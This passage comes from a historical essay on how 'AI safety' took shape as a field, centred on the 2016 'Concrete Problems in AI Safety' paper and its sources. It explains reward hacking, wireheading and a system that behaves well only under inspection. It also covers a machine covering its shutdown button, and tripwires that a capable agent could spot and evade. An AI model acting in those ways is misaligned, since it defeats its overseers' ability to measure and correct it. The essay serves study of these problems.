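Verification and validity come from software assurance, where validity is usually called validation. Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". A verified system can still fail if φ is false, as with the Mars lander's leg sensors, or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner that must collect as much dirt as possible and can also empty its container. It will repeatedly dump and collect the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can rule out this kind of failure, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

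Security draws on the field of computer security, though it overlaps with assurance where attackers exploit ordinary bugs. Control has two separate sources. The short-term part cites research on how people supervise automated systems and the debate over autonomous weapons. The long-term part cites Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal if it were off.

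The citations under verification are split in the same way. For the short term, Russell and colleagues cite Tacchella, Spears, Schumann on neural networks in critical systems, and Platzer on proofs about continuous motion. For the long term, they cite Good, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and MIRI. Named engineering work in an agenda that futurists helped to write is much better evidence of contact than a resemblance between ideas. But the engineering work cited was mostly on assurance and control. The agenda doesn't mention adversarial examples or safe exploration, although researchers had published on both.

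Little changed between the draft of 23 January 2015 and the version published in *AI Magazine* later that year, and the four headings stayed the same. Russell and colleagues removed a proposal for research on stronger guarantees about machine learning, although they still call such guarantees "an area we highlighted" in the long-term part. They also cut a list of techniques for programming ethical reasoning. In the draft, they described inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's preferences from their behaviour, as assuming that the person is also a reinforcement learner. In the published version, they described it as assuming only that the person is rational or nearly so. They replaced the closing words "and aligned with human interests" with a reply to critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

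Both versions present the agenda as a continuation of the AAAI panel's work, which is a generous reading of the panel. In a passage on keeping control of AI, Russell and colleagues quote the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion but replace its doubts about a large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis. Horvitz and Selman commented on the document, so they may not have objected.

The Future of Life Institute also wrote a longer guide for potential grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015). It credits MIRI's technical agenda and covers ordinary software engineering in more depth than the shorter document. One passage combines the engineers' methods and the futurists' worry in a single research question. It considers which bugs would be most dangerous if somebody built a superintelligence while formal verification was still too expensive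 to use. Its example is numerical overflows that never occur in ordinary testing, and it suggests that programming languages should raise an error when a number overflows.

### Two views from machine-learning researchers

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who had sat on the 2009 panel, was president of the AAAI by 2015. On 26 January, three days after the date on the draft, he and Horvitz published a blog post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In October they set out their position at greater length in Communications of the ACM. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, name five kinds of risk:

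- bugs, including the failure of learned systems in situations nobody foresaw
- cyberattacks, including tampering with training data
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", their name for a machine that carries out a badly worded order literally
- shared autonomy, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot without understanding the situation
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

They asked computer scientists to focus on these near-term risks. They doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, because they thought it conflicted with the limits that complexity theory places on learning and reasoning algorithms. But they acknowledged that nobody had studied the possibility formally in any depth, and they wanted research on loss of control even if the risk was very small and distant.

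Dietterich and Horvitz illustrate the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles per hour. They call the problem an old one and describe many stories of runaway superintelligence as variations on it. They say a system should work out what people intend and ask when it is unsure. If they are right, engineers and futurists were studying the same failure at different scales, and progress on cars should help with later machines. MIRI's example of the deceived inspectors is a reason to doubt this. Engineers can see a car speeding and correct it after the first test drive, but they may not get that chance with a system that behaves well only during tests.

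Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, tried to separate what the two groups had in common from what they did not. *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (Steinhardt, 2015) asked first whether AI deserves as much care as a bridge, and then whether it deserves more. On the first question, he thought machine learning fell short of normal engineering standards because its models were opaque, hard to divide into separate parts and easily disrupted by new data, and nobody could say in advance when they would work. He cited a program for finding names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked similar. The example came from research on this problem, known as distribution shift, so his argument about AI safety drew on evidence from the robustness stream.

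On the second question, Steinhardt thought that highly capable AI probably needed extraordinary precautions as well. A bridge has a few tasks, such as not falling down, and engineers know which properties of steel and concrete matter for them. A general AI would have many tasks, and it might improve too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes. He also saw a lasting difference between knowledge and values. A machine with false beliefs will make wrong predictions and can notice them, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. This argument draws more on the futurists, and Steinhardt relates it to Bostrom's view that a machine can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. He thanks Muehlhauser and Karnofsky for comments, along with Percy Liang, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford.

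### Who first said "AI safety"?

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) states that Yampolskiy coined "AI Safety" in 2010 as shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". The second author appears to be Microsoft's spelling checker, so the claim rests on Yampolskiy's own word. He adds that somebody may have used the phrase informally before, and a footnote mentions M. Rodd's article "Safe AI—is this possible?", published in an engineering journal in 1995. The 2011 paper shows that Yampolskiy used the longer phrase early, but not that he was the first to use the shorter one. Someone could easily have combined two such common words before 2010, but whether anyone did is still an open question.

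Engineers had worked on the subject under other names. In 2000 John Fox and Subrata Das published a book on AI in hazardous applications such as medicine. In MIRI's interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Muehlhauser applied the new label "AI safety" to this research, which was by then at least fourteen years old. Searching the literature only for that phrase will therefore miss much of the engineering work.

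There is better evidence that Yampolskiy influenced the futurists' vocabulary than that he invented the term, as he claims. His co-author Joshua Fox was associated with MIRI, and MIRI's August 2014 essay uses the full phrase "AI safety engineering" and cites Yampolskiy's work on confinement. Yampolskiy used the phrase mainly to mean the control of superintelligent machines, but in Steinhardt's essay, a year after MIRI's, it also covered unreliable classifiers.

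That change fits the account in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, which describes the broader meaning of "AI safety" as a bid for respectability. Steinhardt's advice to MIRI in January 2014 was partly about how to present the problem to other researchers. But in his essay he treats fragile models as worth fixing in their own right, so presentation can't have been his only motive. According to the same account, some in the community later promoted "AI existential safety" because they thought "AI safety" had become too broad.

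In 2016 Yampolskiy listed eleven web pages as evidence that the name "AI safety" had caught on, most of them from futurist organisations or their allies. One is the Future of Life Institute's page on the Puerto Rico meeting. The organisers had called the meeting "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", but the page's address, dated October 2015, contains the phrase "AI safety conference".

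## The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and its sources

Six machine-learning researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. The paper describes five research problems, reviews earlier work on them and proposes experiments.

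Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of an AI system, which excludes attacks and deliberate misuse. They say the same issue arises in almost any engineering discipline, but they cite Steinhardt's 2015 essay for this rather than an engineering text.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies accidents by what went wrong in the design. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, in which case the system would do harm even if it learned perfectly from unlimited data. "Negative side effects" and "reward hacking" are problems of this type. In "scalable oversight", the designer can judge the system's behaviour correctly but finds it impractical to do so often. In "safe exploration" and "robustness to distributional shift", the objective is right, but the system may behave badly because it is still learning or has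 learned from unsuitable data.

Amodei and colleagues expected safety problems to matter more as reinforcement learning spread, environments became more complicated, and systems began to act on their own. A system that only transcribes speech can do limited harm, but one that runs an industrial plant may do damage before anyone can step in. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office.

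### Side effects and the trouble with changing nothing

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for carrying a box across a room. A vase stands on the direct path, and going around it takes extra time, which lowers the reward by 1. If the reward doesn't account for the vase, the robot knocks it over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore look for a general penalty on changing the environment.

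The simplest version penalizes the distance between the present state and the starting state, d(sₜ, s₀). Suppose the penalty is λ for each object that differs from the start. The direct path earns 10 − 2λ, because both the box and the vase have moved, and the detour earns 9 − λ. With any λ between 1 and 9, the robot takes the detour. But suppose somebody then puts a cup of coffee on the desk. The cup was not there at the start, so the robot can avoid a penalty of λ by taking it away. This penalty makes the robot resist every change, including changes that people make and changes that would have happened anyway.

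A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still. The coffee would be on the desk either way, so the robot leaves it alone. But "standing still" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The designer could instead use a safe but mediocre policy as the baseline and let the robot improve on it, an approach Amodei and colleagues find "somewhat reminiscent" of reachability analysis. The measure of distance is also a problem, because a spinning fan can count as always changing or always the same, depending on how the designer describes the room.

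Another approach is to keep the robot out of positions from which it could easily do damage. It should not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it does not plan to use the water there. Researchers already had a measure of an agent's potential influence, called empowerment. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's future actions and the future state, or roughly how many bits about the actions an observer could recover from the resulting state. Researchers had usually rewarded agents for having more empowerment.

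Penalising empowerment would not quite work. A button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. If a bystander writes down ten yes-or-no choices the agent makes, that counts as ten bits, although nothing important has happened. The penalty could even lead the robot to break the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

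Amodei and colleagues also suggest learning the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Alternatively, the robot could work out what the people around it want and let them switch it off if it gets this wrong. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had just studied switching agents off in a paper on "safely interruptible agents". For a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues propose a simulated room with a block to move and many vases, arranged differently in every episode. The experiment would test whether an agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

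### Rewards that a system can game

A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make new ones. Amodei and colleagues identify several general causes of such reward hacking. An agent often has only an imperfect view of what it should achieve. A complicated system has more bugs to exploit. If a neural network calculates the reward, adversarial examples may fool it. A good measure can also stop being one when it becomes the target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Bleach use may be a good measure of cleaning, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. An agent might also tamper with the sensor or computer that registers its reward, which is called wireheading.

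Some of these problems had already occurred. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Reinforcement learning agents had won video games by exploiting glitches. But Amodei and colleagues concede that the simple systems of 2016 might not have these problems, or that engineers could correct them during development without much harm.

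"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that it makes more sense to work on the causes of bad objectives than to correct each one when somebody notices it, because the same few causes keep producing them. Capping the reward removes the attraction of rare, enormous payoffs, but it doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no messes. If the reward is minus the number of visible messes, a robot with its eyes closed already earns zero, the same as a robot with its eyes open in a clean office.

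Their other remedies are more elaborate, and each has a weakness that they mostly point out themselves:

- The designer could combine several measures, for example by counting only the lowest, but one trick may fool them all.
- A second agent could search for situations that the first one rates highly and a person rates badly. It would have to be the more capable of the two.
- The designer could train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, so that the agent can't influence it. It also can't improve any more.
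- An agent that has already rewritten its reward loses nothing by having done so, but the designer could charge it for *planning* to.
- "Trip wires" are weaknesses that the designer plants on purpose and watches. A capable agent might recognise them and cheat elsewhere.

The experiment Amodei and colleagues suggest builds on the "delusion box", which Mark Ring and Orseau described in 2011. The box lets an agent alter its own observations, and standard reinforcement learning agents use it to make themselves appear to earn high reward. Amodei and colleagues wanted environments in which such a device occurs naturally. In a detailed physics simulation, for instance, an agent might bend the light that reaches its own camera. They would then try to train agents that pursue the external goal even when they could alter their observations instead.

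### Judgements that cost too much

The office robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray mobile phones. Such distinctions can be subtle, since a concert ticket becomes rubbish once the concert is over. The robot could ask everyone in the building about every object, but Amodei said in a podcast conversation, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, that nobody would sell a robot like that and that he might as well clean the house himself.

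A designer can replace the time-consuming judgement with a quick one, such as whether any dirt is visible, but then the robot may hide the dirt. Amodei and colleagues propose "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" instead. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, but its score depends on all of them. If the reward appears in one episode out of ten, an agent that ignores the other nine needs ten times as many episodes to see the same number of rewards. The challenge is for the agent to learn almost as fast as it would if it saw its reward in every episode.

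To do this, the agent has to find easily observed signs that predict the true reward and learn when to trust them. The robot might discover that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed inspection, and later that the answer is usually yes when no dirt is visible. Sweeping a mess under the rug makes these signs unreliable, so a robot that is occasionally subject to a full inspection has a reason not to do it, provided that the inspector looks under the rug.

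Two existing methods might also help. In distant supervision, people give general hints, such as that every sentence contains at least one noun, instead of labelling each case. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, whose rewards it sets. The sub-agents may neglect the top-level agent's real goals, much as people fear that the top-level agent will neglect theirs. The paper proposes starting with experiments in which an agent balances a pole or swings up a pendulum but sees its reward in only a random 10% of episodes, and then moving on to Atari games.

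### Mistakes during and after learning

A robot that is trying out mopping strategies should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Common exploration methods don't try to avoid such dangers, because they choose actions at random or assume the best about anything new. Engineers usually handled this by programming an automatic response to each danger, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know what they are, but they doubt that anyone could list every way to wreck a power grid.

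Most of the remedies for unsafe exploration in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" come from earlier research, including criteria that penalise rare disasters and Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent always be able to return from wherever it goes. The paper also lists learning from expert demonstrations, practising in simulation, and asking a person about risky actions. Asking a person runs into the oversight problem again, because the agent may act too often or too fast for anyone to check. Nobody had yet tested the risk criteria with deep neural networks. The paper suggests an experiment using a varied set of toy worlds whose dangers an attentive agent could predict, since an agent that trains on one Mars rover simulation may only memorise its craters.

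"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates distribution shift with a robot that has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and then uses them in an office. The robot has never seen a pet, so it may try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues want a system that often performs well on new data and also detects when it is performing badly. They think importance weighting, the standard method, could let a system fail without warning because it relies on the untestable assumption of covariate shift.

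They put some hope in a different approach that economists had developed, which is to assume less. Suppose that

y = w*·x + v, where E[v | x] = 0

so the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise v that averages zero for every input. The noise may otherwise have any distribution at all. These assumptions are enough to recover the weights w*, and w* remains the best choice, by squared error, when the distribution of x changes. It was unclear whether such methods would work for anything as complicated as speech or vision.

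Amodei and colleagues also borrow the idea of a contract from software design. Under a contract, a component guarantees certain behaviour if its inputs meet stated conditions, much like the "if φ, then ψ" theorems in the Puerto Rico research agenda. Most machine-learning systems have a very fragile contract because they work reliably only if the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data. That condition is hard to check and rarely true. As an experiment, Amodei and colleagues propose training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence remains accurate on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions get worse.

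### What the reference list contains

The bibliography has 170 numbered entries. The table shows how many of these entries each of the five problem sections cites, including in footnotes. A work cited in two sections counts in both.

| Problem | Entries cited | Sources in machine learning, statistics and engineering | Futurist and related sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 12 | Reachability analysis, robust Markov decision processes, empowerment | Armstrong on low-impact agents, Orseau and Armstrong on interruption |
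| Reward hacking | 26 | Adversarial examples, advertising systems, evolved circuits, Goodhart's law | Dewey and Yampolskiy on goals and wireheading, Ring and Orseau on the delusion box |
| Scalable oversight | 10 | Learning from few or rough labels, hierarchical reinforcement learning | None in the numbered list |
| Safe exploration | 17 | Risk-sensitive learning, reversible exploration, robust control | None |
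| Distribution shift | 63 | Covariate shift, anomaly detection, econometrics, causal inference | None |

These figures are a poor measure of how much earlier research existed. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems, but they cite only 17 works on it because they refer readers to two surveys, one of them by García and Fernández. They report much less earlier work on reward hacking and side effects, yet the reward hacking section cites 26 entries because it takes examples and possible remedies from many kinds of sources, including a recording of someone running arbitrary code from inside a Super Mario game. The reference list also has errors. One work on advertising systems appears twice, as a preprint and as a journal article, and a sociology chapter called "Networks and economic life" is cited for a statement about a statistical method,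 presumably by mistake.

There is strong evidence that the sections on safe exploration and distribution shift descend from earlier technical work. Amodei and colleagues cite the earlier papers, describe their methods and sometimes reproduce their formulas, and they cite nothing from the futurist stream in either section. The earlier papers include Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift and econometric papers dating back to 1949.

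The paper's discussion of side effects has mixed origins. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, had discussed a version of the problem in 2012 under the heading "low impact agents". Several of the tools they consider come from control theory and operations research. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner had addressed the same problem in more detail than Armstrong, but the paper mentions it only in a paragraph on other calls for safety research, noting that it dealt mainly with classical planning. The planner needed somebody to write down everything worth protecting, which Amodei and colleagues hoped to avoid.

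Reward hacking has the clearest futurist origins. Amodei and colleagues introduce it as "a generalization of the wireheading problem", and much of the literature on wireheading came from people thinking about very advanced machines. In 2011 Daniel Dewey, also of Bostrom's institute, published on the choice of goals for such machines in the same conference volume on artificial general intelligence as Ring and Orseau. Yampolskiy followed in 2014. Viktoriya Krakovna treated "reward hacking" and "wireheading" as synonyms when she welcomed the paper on the Future of Life Institute's website in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016). Still, the generalisation changed the idea by putting an imagined machine that seizes control of its own reward into the same category as an advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular.

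Roytburg and Miller connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclips and reward hacking with Yudkowsky's deceptive machines. The citations don't support these connections very well. Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky in the introduction and in a closing review of other communities, but not in any of the five problem sections. The traceable futurist influence in those sections comes from more technical papers by less famous people.

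Citation counts are most misleading for scalable oversight. None of the ten works cited there comes from the futurist stream, but according to a footnote, the discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily" on an informal essay by one of the paper's six authors. The address given is that of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Christiano's other essays there include "Scalable AI control" and "Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem". The second concerns a problem close to the one Yampolskiy and Fox had called their grand challenge.

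The Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, also describes it differently from the paper. The institute's *Supervising AI Growth* explains that Christiano wanted people to be able to measure how well machines do what people want, even after those machines surpass human intelligence. In the 2016 paper, the difficulty is that people have limited time. An inspector with a few hours can judge whether an office is clean, but more hours might not help someone judge the plans of a machine that understands the world better than people do. The methods in the paper address the shortage of time, but the paper does not discuss whether they also help when people lack understanding.

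### Gaps on both sides

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues distance themselves from philosophical work on AI safety, which counts against the view that the paper turned philosophy into engineering. They write that discussing extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that accidents can be discussed productively without them. They describe the "futurist community" in one paragraph, where they observe that MIRI's work is more philosophical than theirs and has not focused much on modern machine learning. That paragraph cites eleven works. Only one of them, a 2014 paper by Dewey on designing rewards, is also cited in the sections on the five problems, although those sections cite three other works by Dewey or Armstrong.

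The engineering account also has problems. The paper's reference list contains no work by Leveson or Rushby, and the paper doesn't discuss fault trees, hazard analysis or safety cases. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticised its view of accidents as too narrow for systems in real use. Outside the futurist stream, the paper drew mainly on machine learning, statistics and control theory, and few researchers in those fields thought of themselves as safety engineers.

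Amodei and colleagues mention engineers who prove things about aircraft and traffic control, calling them the "cyber-physical systems community". They praise an "impressive and successful" effort to verify the entire American collision avoidance system for aircraft. Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues had verified only part of that system, and not all of its advice had passed. The mistake suggests that Amodei and colleagues did not know this literature well. They say that formal verification is often infeasible for modern machine learning, which was true of large neural networks. In the section on reward hacking, however, they recommend it for parts of a system, together with ordinary testing and sandboxing, a security technique that isolates a program. They also imagine a small, highly reliable "core" that keeps the rest of the system behaving properly.

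Adversarial attacks are also missing from the five problems, because the paper's definition of an accident does not cover harm caused by an adversary. The paper lists them under "related problems", in a line on security that cites Barreno and colleagues, among others, but nothing by Biggio. Adversarial examples do appear twice in the section on reward hacking, once as a weakness of learned rewards and once with adversarial training as a possible defence. There the agent itself acts as the attacker, searching for inputs that its own reward function gets wrong. This can happen without anyone intending harm, so security and safety are hard to separate here.

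The acknowledgements list 29 people, including Dewey, Krakovna, Holden Karnofsky, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. They also include Ian Goodfellow, who had helped explain adversarial examples, and Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google. Leveson, Rushby, Platzer and Tomlin are not among them. The Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's share of the work through the grant programme that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

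Karnofsky (2016) announced the paper on the blog of another funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, which he led, and disclosed that four of its six authors were the project's "friends and technical advisors". He recommended it as an example of the research his organisation would be most excited to fund. So most of the group already had connections with people who worried about advanced AI. This is evidence of contact, but we can't tell from it which ideas came from whom. Steinhardt, for example, could advise a funder concerned about superintelligence and still have learned about distribution shift from statisticians.

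### Was "concrete" a finding?

Amodei described the paper's origins to Conn's listeners two months after it came out. He said that while working on speech recognition, he had found that a system could do very well on clear American speech and terribly on noisy or accented speech. At Google he saw the aftermath of a photo application labelling Black people as gorillas. He attributed the error partly to training data that consisted largely of white people, and thought the program should have detected that the input was unfamiliar.

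He then went through the machine-learning literature and found scattered discussions of such failures, often old and often about particular applications. He found the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who came from outside the field, "thought provoking" but wanted to stay with the kinds of system that people were building. He saw a "middle space" between that literature and their work for general thinking about current systems.

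The five problem sections of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cite 121 different references, only seven of which appear in more than one section. This small overlap suggests that the earlier researchers did not see themselves as one field, although Amodei and colleagues chose what to cite.

The order of events is less certain. In August 2016 Amodei said he had worked in AI for "a couple of years". Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that he, Steinhardt and Karnofsky met MIRI in 2013 to discuss its strategy. So he had heard the futurists' case, and probably formed an opinion of it, before he trained speech recognisers. The failures he saw at work may have persuaded him that the subject was worth studying, but he already knew about it. He was also speaking on a Future of Life Institute podcast, whose listeners cared about both sides, so he had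 some reason to present the paper as a bridge between them.

The companies' announcements stressed the paper's contrast with earlier discussion of AI safety. On Google's research blog, Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) called most of that discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Christiano and Greg Brockman, noted that many machine-learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Its list began with safe exploration and distribution shift, which those researchers would recognise, whereas Google kept the paper's order and began with side effects. OpenAI acknowledged that many of the problems were not new, and Olah said that the field had already thought "quite a bit" about most of them.

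Years later, after helping to found the AI company Anthropic, Amodei and Olah discussed the paper with their co-founders in a recorded conversation, *Building Anthropic*. Amodei says that people usually discussed AI safety abstractly and that he and Olah wanted to ground it in the machine learning of the time. Another speaker, evidently Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". He recalls that the goal was to collect problems people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible co-authors at different institutions. He talked to about twenty researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He thinks the list has not held up that well as a choice of problems, but that it mattered as an exercise in building consensus.

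This is strong testimony, because it comes from one of the paper's two lead authors and does not flatter the paper. It is also consistent with the claim that "AI safety" served to make worries about advanced AI respectable. But a list drawn up to win over sceptics can still be correct, and these problems varied in how concrete they were. Distribution shift was concrete in every sense. Speech recognisers were failing on accents, and researchers could measure how badly. Researchers had also developed algorithms and run experiments on safe exploration, and unsafe exploration had broken helicopters. For side effects, the more dangerous forms of reward hacking, and oversight, "concrete" meant that somebody could design an experiment, not that anyone had run one or that the harm had occurred. Olah described the five problems as "minor issues today".

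"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments rather than reporting findings, but the results of an experiment can contradict the person who proposed it. Amodei described his disagreement with the people he called "the AI safety community" as tactical. He did not deny that extreme scenarios might happen. He thought Bostrom's scenarios would result from the same five problems in a machine more powerful than people, and that researchers would learn more by testing a small version, seeing which part of the fear was justified and trying again. His view resembles Dietterich and Horvitz's, and MIRI's example of the deceived inspectors counts against both.

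Amodei was pleased that Oren Etzioni, Weld's co-author from 1994 and by then a prominent critic of fears about superintelligence, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei attributed Etzioni's earlier doubts to the vagueness of the subject. But in an interview with GeekWire, Etzioni objected that the existential risk was "way overblown", less likely than a deadly asteroid and hundreds of years away. The paper does not answer that objection. Etzioni probably approved of the paper because he could support the research without changing his mind about the risk.

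The futurists were pleased as well. Krakovna called the paper a milestone, and MIRI called it a "very promising" agenda in its newsletter. MIRI had its own machine-learning agenda that year, in which Taylor and three colleagues (2016) listed eight research areas and named two main obstacles, specifying the right objective and avoiding harm when the objective is not quite right. These obstacles resemble the first type of accident in "Concrete Problems." Taylor had discussed that paper with its writers, so the two groups may have influenced each other, or both may have drawn on the same conversations.

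In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cited the Puerto Rico agenda, MIRI's agendas and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in a single parenthesis, as taxonomies of problems in "the field of AI safety". Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, later helped write a replacement for its list of problems, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021).

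## Researchers who moved between reliability and long-term alignment, 2014 to 2019

The case for separate origins would be strongest if the researchers who joined the two sides had worked on unreliable machines before they met the futurists' arguments. Amodei met those arguments before he took a job in machine learning. In October 2013, while he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he spent a meeting arguing with Yudkowsky about how to make a superintelligent machine safe. In 2016, however, he gave the opposite order, saying that brittle speech recognisers had led him to safety.

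### The argument of October 2013

Karnofsky called the meeting, and Steinhardt and Muehlhauser also took part. All five participants approved the summary of their disagreements that MIRI (2014) published. In the edited transcript that MIRI released with it, the appeals to safety engineering come from the futurists. Muehlhauser compared a safe AI to autopilot software, whose designers need guarantees about its behaviour and so choose a different architecture from the start. He also mentioned robots sent to Mars, for which engineers combine tests, proofs and spare hardware. Steinhardt thought the Mars example would not carry over to more complicated settings, because in space "there's not that much stuff."

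Steinhardt trusted statistical guarantees more than Yudkowsky, who accepted them only for what they literally cover. Yudkowsky said that if a thousand independent draws from a barrel all succeed, the next has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. (The chance is 1 in 1,002 if all failure rates are assumed equally likely beforehand.) But a real-world trial that follows ten thousand simulated ones is not a draw from the same barrel, a problem he called "context change". This is the same problem as distribution shift, so Amodei had already heard a futurist describe that danger, though the idea came from statisticians.

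Yudkowsky described a class of failures that Amodei and Steinhardt found implausible. His example was a machine that is supposed to make people happy but maximises the number of smiling faces, and so covers the universe with them. Less than three years later, Amodei and Steinhardt included reward hacking among their five problems. They may have changed their minds, or they may have come to expect the mild cases while still doubting the extreme one.

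Yudkowsky also asked for a machine that can rewrite itself but keeps its own shutdown button. Steinhardt was sure that researchers in program verification had solved minor variations on this. He suggested taking any algorithm, making it read an input every thousand steps, and having it halt whenever the input is 1. Yudkowsky replied that this is a property of the computer that a mind runs on. A machine with the goal of stacking blocks as high as possible could build a new computer without the check, or cover the button, because it will stack fewer blocks if somebody turns it off. He wanted a machine with no incentive to do either. Proving that Steinhardt's program always halts on command would not solve that problem.

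They also disagreed about how to recruit academics. Amodei thought a clear description of a problem in English would be enough, because academics could turn it into mathematics themselves. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve at least half of each problem first. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took Amodei's approach, describing its problems mostly in words and inviting others to solve them. This disagreement with MIRI may therefore have influenced the paper's form, even where its contents came from statistics.

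### Steinhardt, Amodei and Olah

Steinhardt gave Muehlhauser more advice in January 2014, according to MIRI's notes. He wanted to replace one very hard problem with a graded series of problems, from those in current systems to those in systems a few decades later. Muehlhauser objected that nobody could test a self-improving machine, switch it off, adjust it and test it again. Steinhardt suggested starting with formal specification. Researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets its requirements, but few worked on finding requirements that match what people want. He also said that he rejected some of the theses on MIRI's website, including the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. He thought people could care about long-term safety without believing them.

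One technical idea may have passed between Muehlhauser and Steinhardt. Muehlhauser imagined an AI with a small decision-making core that engineers would formally verify, as Gerwin Klein had verified the seL4 operating system kernel. The AI's vision and movement could use any methods that worked. "Concrete Problems", which Steinhardt co-wrote, describes a similar "core". But computer security researchers had built systems around small trusted kernels for decades, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

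Amodei explained his change of career to Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He had studied the brain to understand intelligence, but by the end of his postdoctoral work AI was working well enough that building it seemed a better way to do that. He hoped that AI would eventually end diseases and wars, and he saw reducing its risks as another way to have a large effect. He saw no reason in principle why a general AI could not destroy humanity, but he rejected the view, which he attributed to people at places like MIRI, that it probably would. He thought the chance that safety would become manageable as general AI approached was "maybe" above 50%, and he compared his work to installing a fire alarm.

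Amodei took his standard of safety from engineering. He told Wiblin that self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade but needed to be 99.999% safe, with a hundred times fewer failures. The same standard would be harder to meet for a general AI, which would act in a much wider range of situations. The blogger jefftk reports a further reason for working on present systems in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei wanted safety research to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for someone with no interest in the distant future, because experiments would then correct researchers' mistakes. He still expected companies to do too little of this research, since much of the benefit would come later.

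Olah's early views are harder to date. In Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky calls Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism". GiveWell is the charity evaluator he co-founded, and effective altruism is a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in the movement worried about advanced AI, so Olah probably knew the futurists' arguments before he worked on "Concrete Problems", but he may already have been studying neural networks when he first encountered those arguments.

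Practical work in machine learning therefore did not lead these three researchers to long-term concerns. Amodei came from biophysics and knew of the concerns before he worked in machine learning. As a doctoral student, Steinhardt was already arguing with Yudkowsky. Their experience with fragile models did, however, determine which problems they chose and which methods they trusted.

### Russell's change of subject

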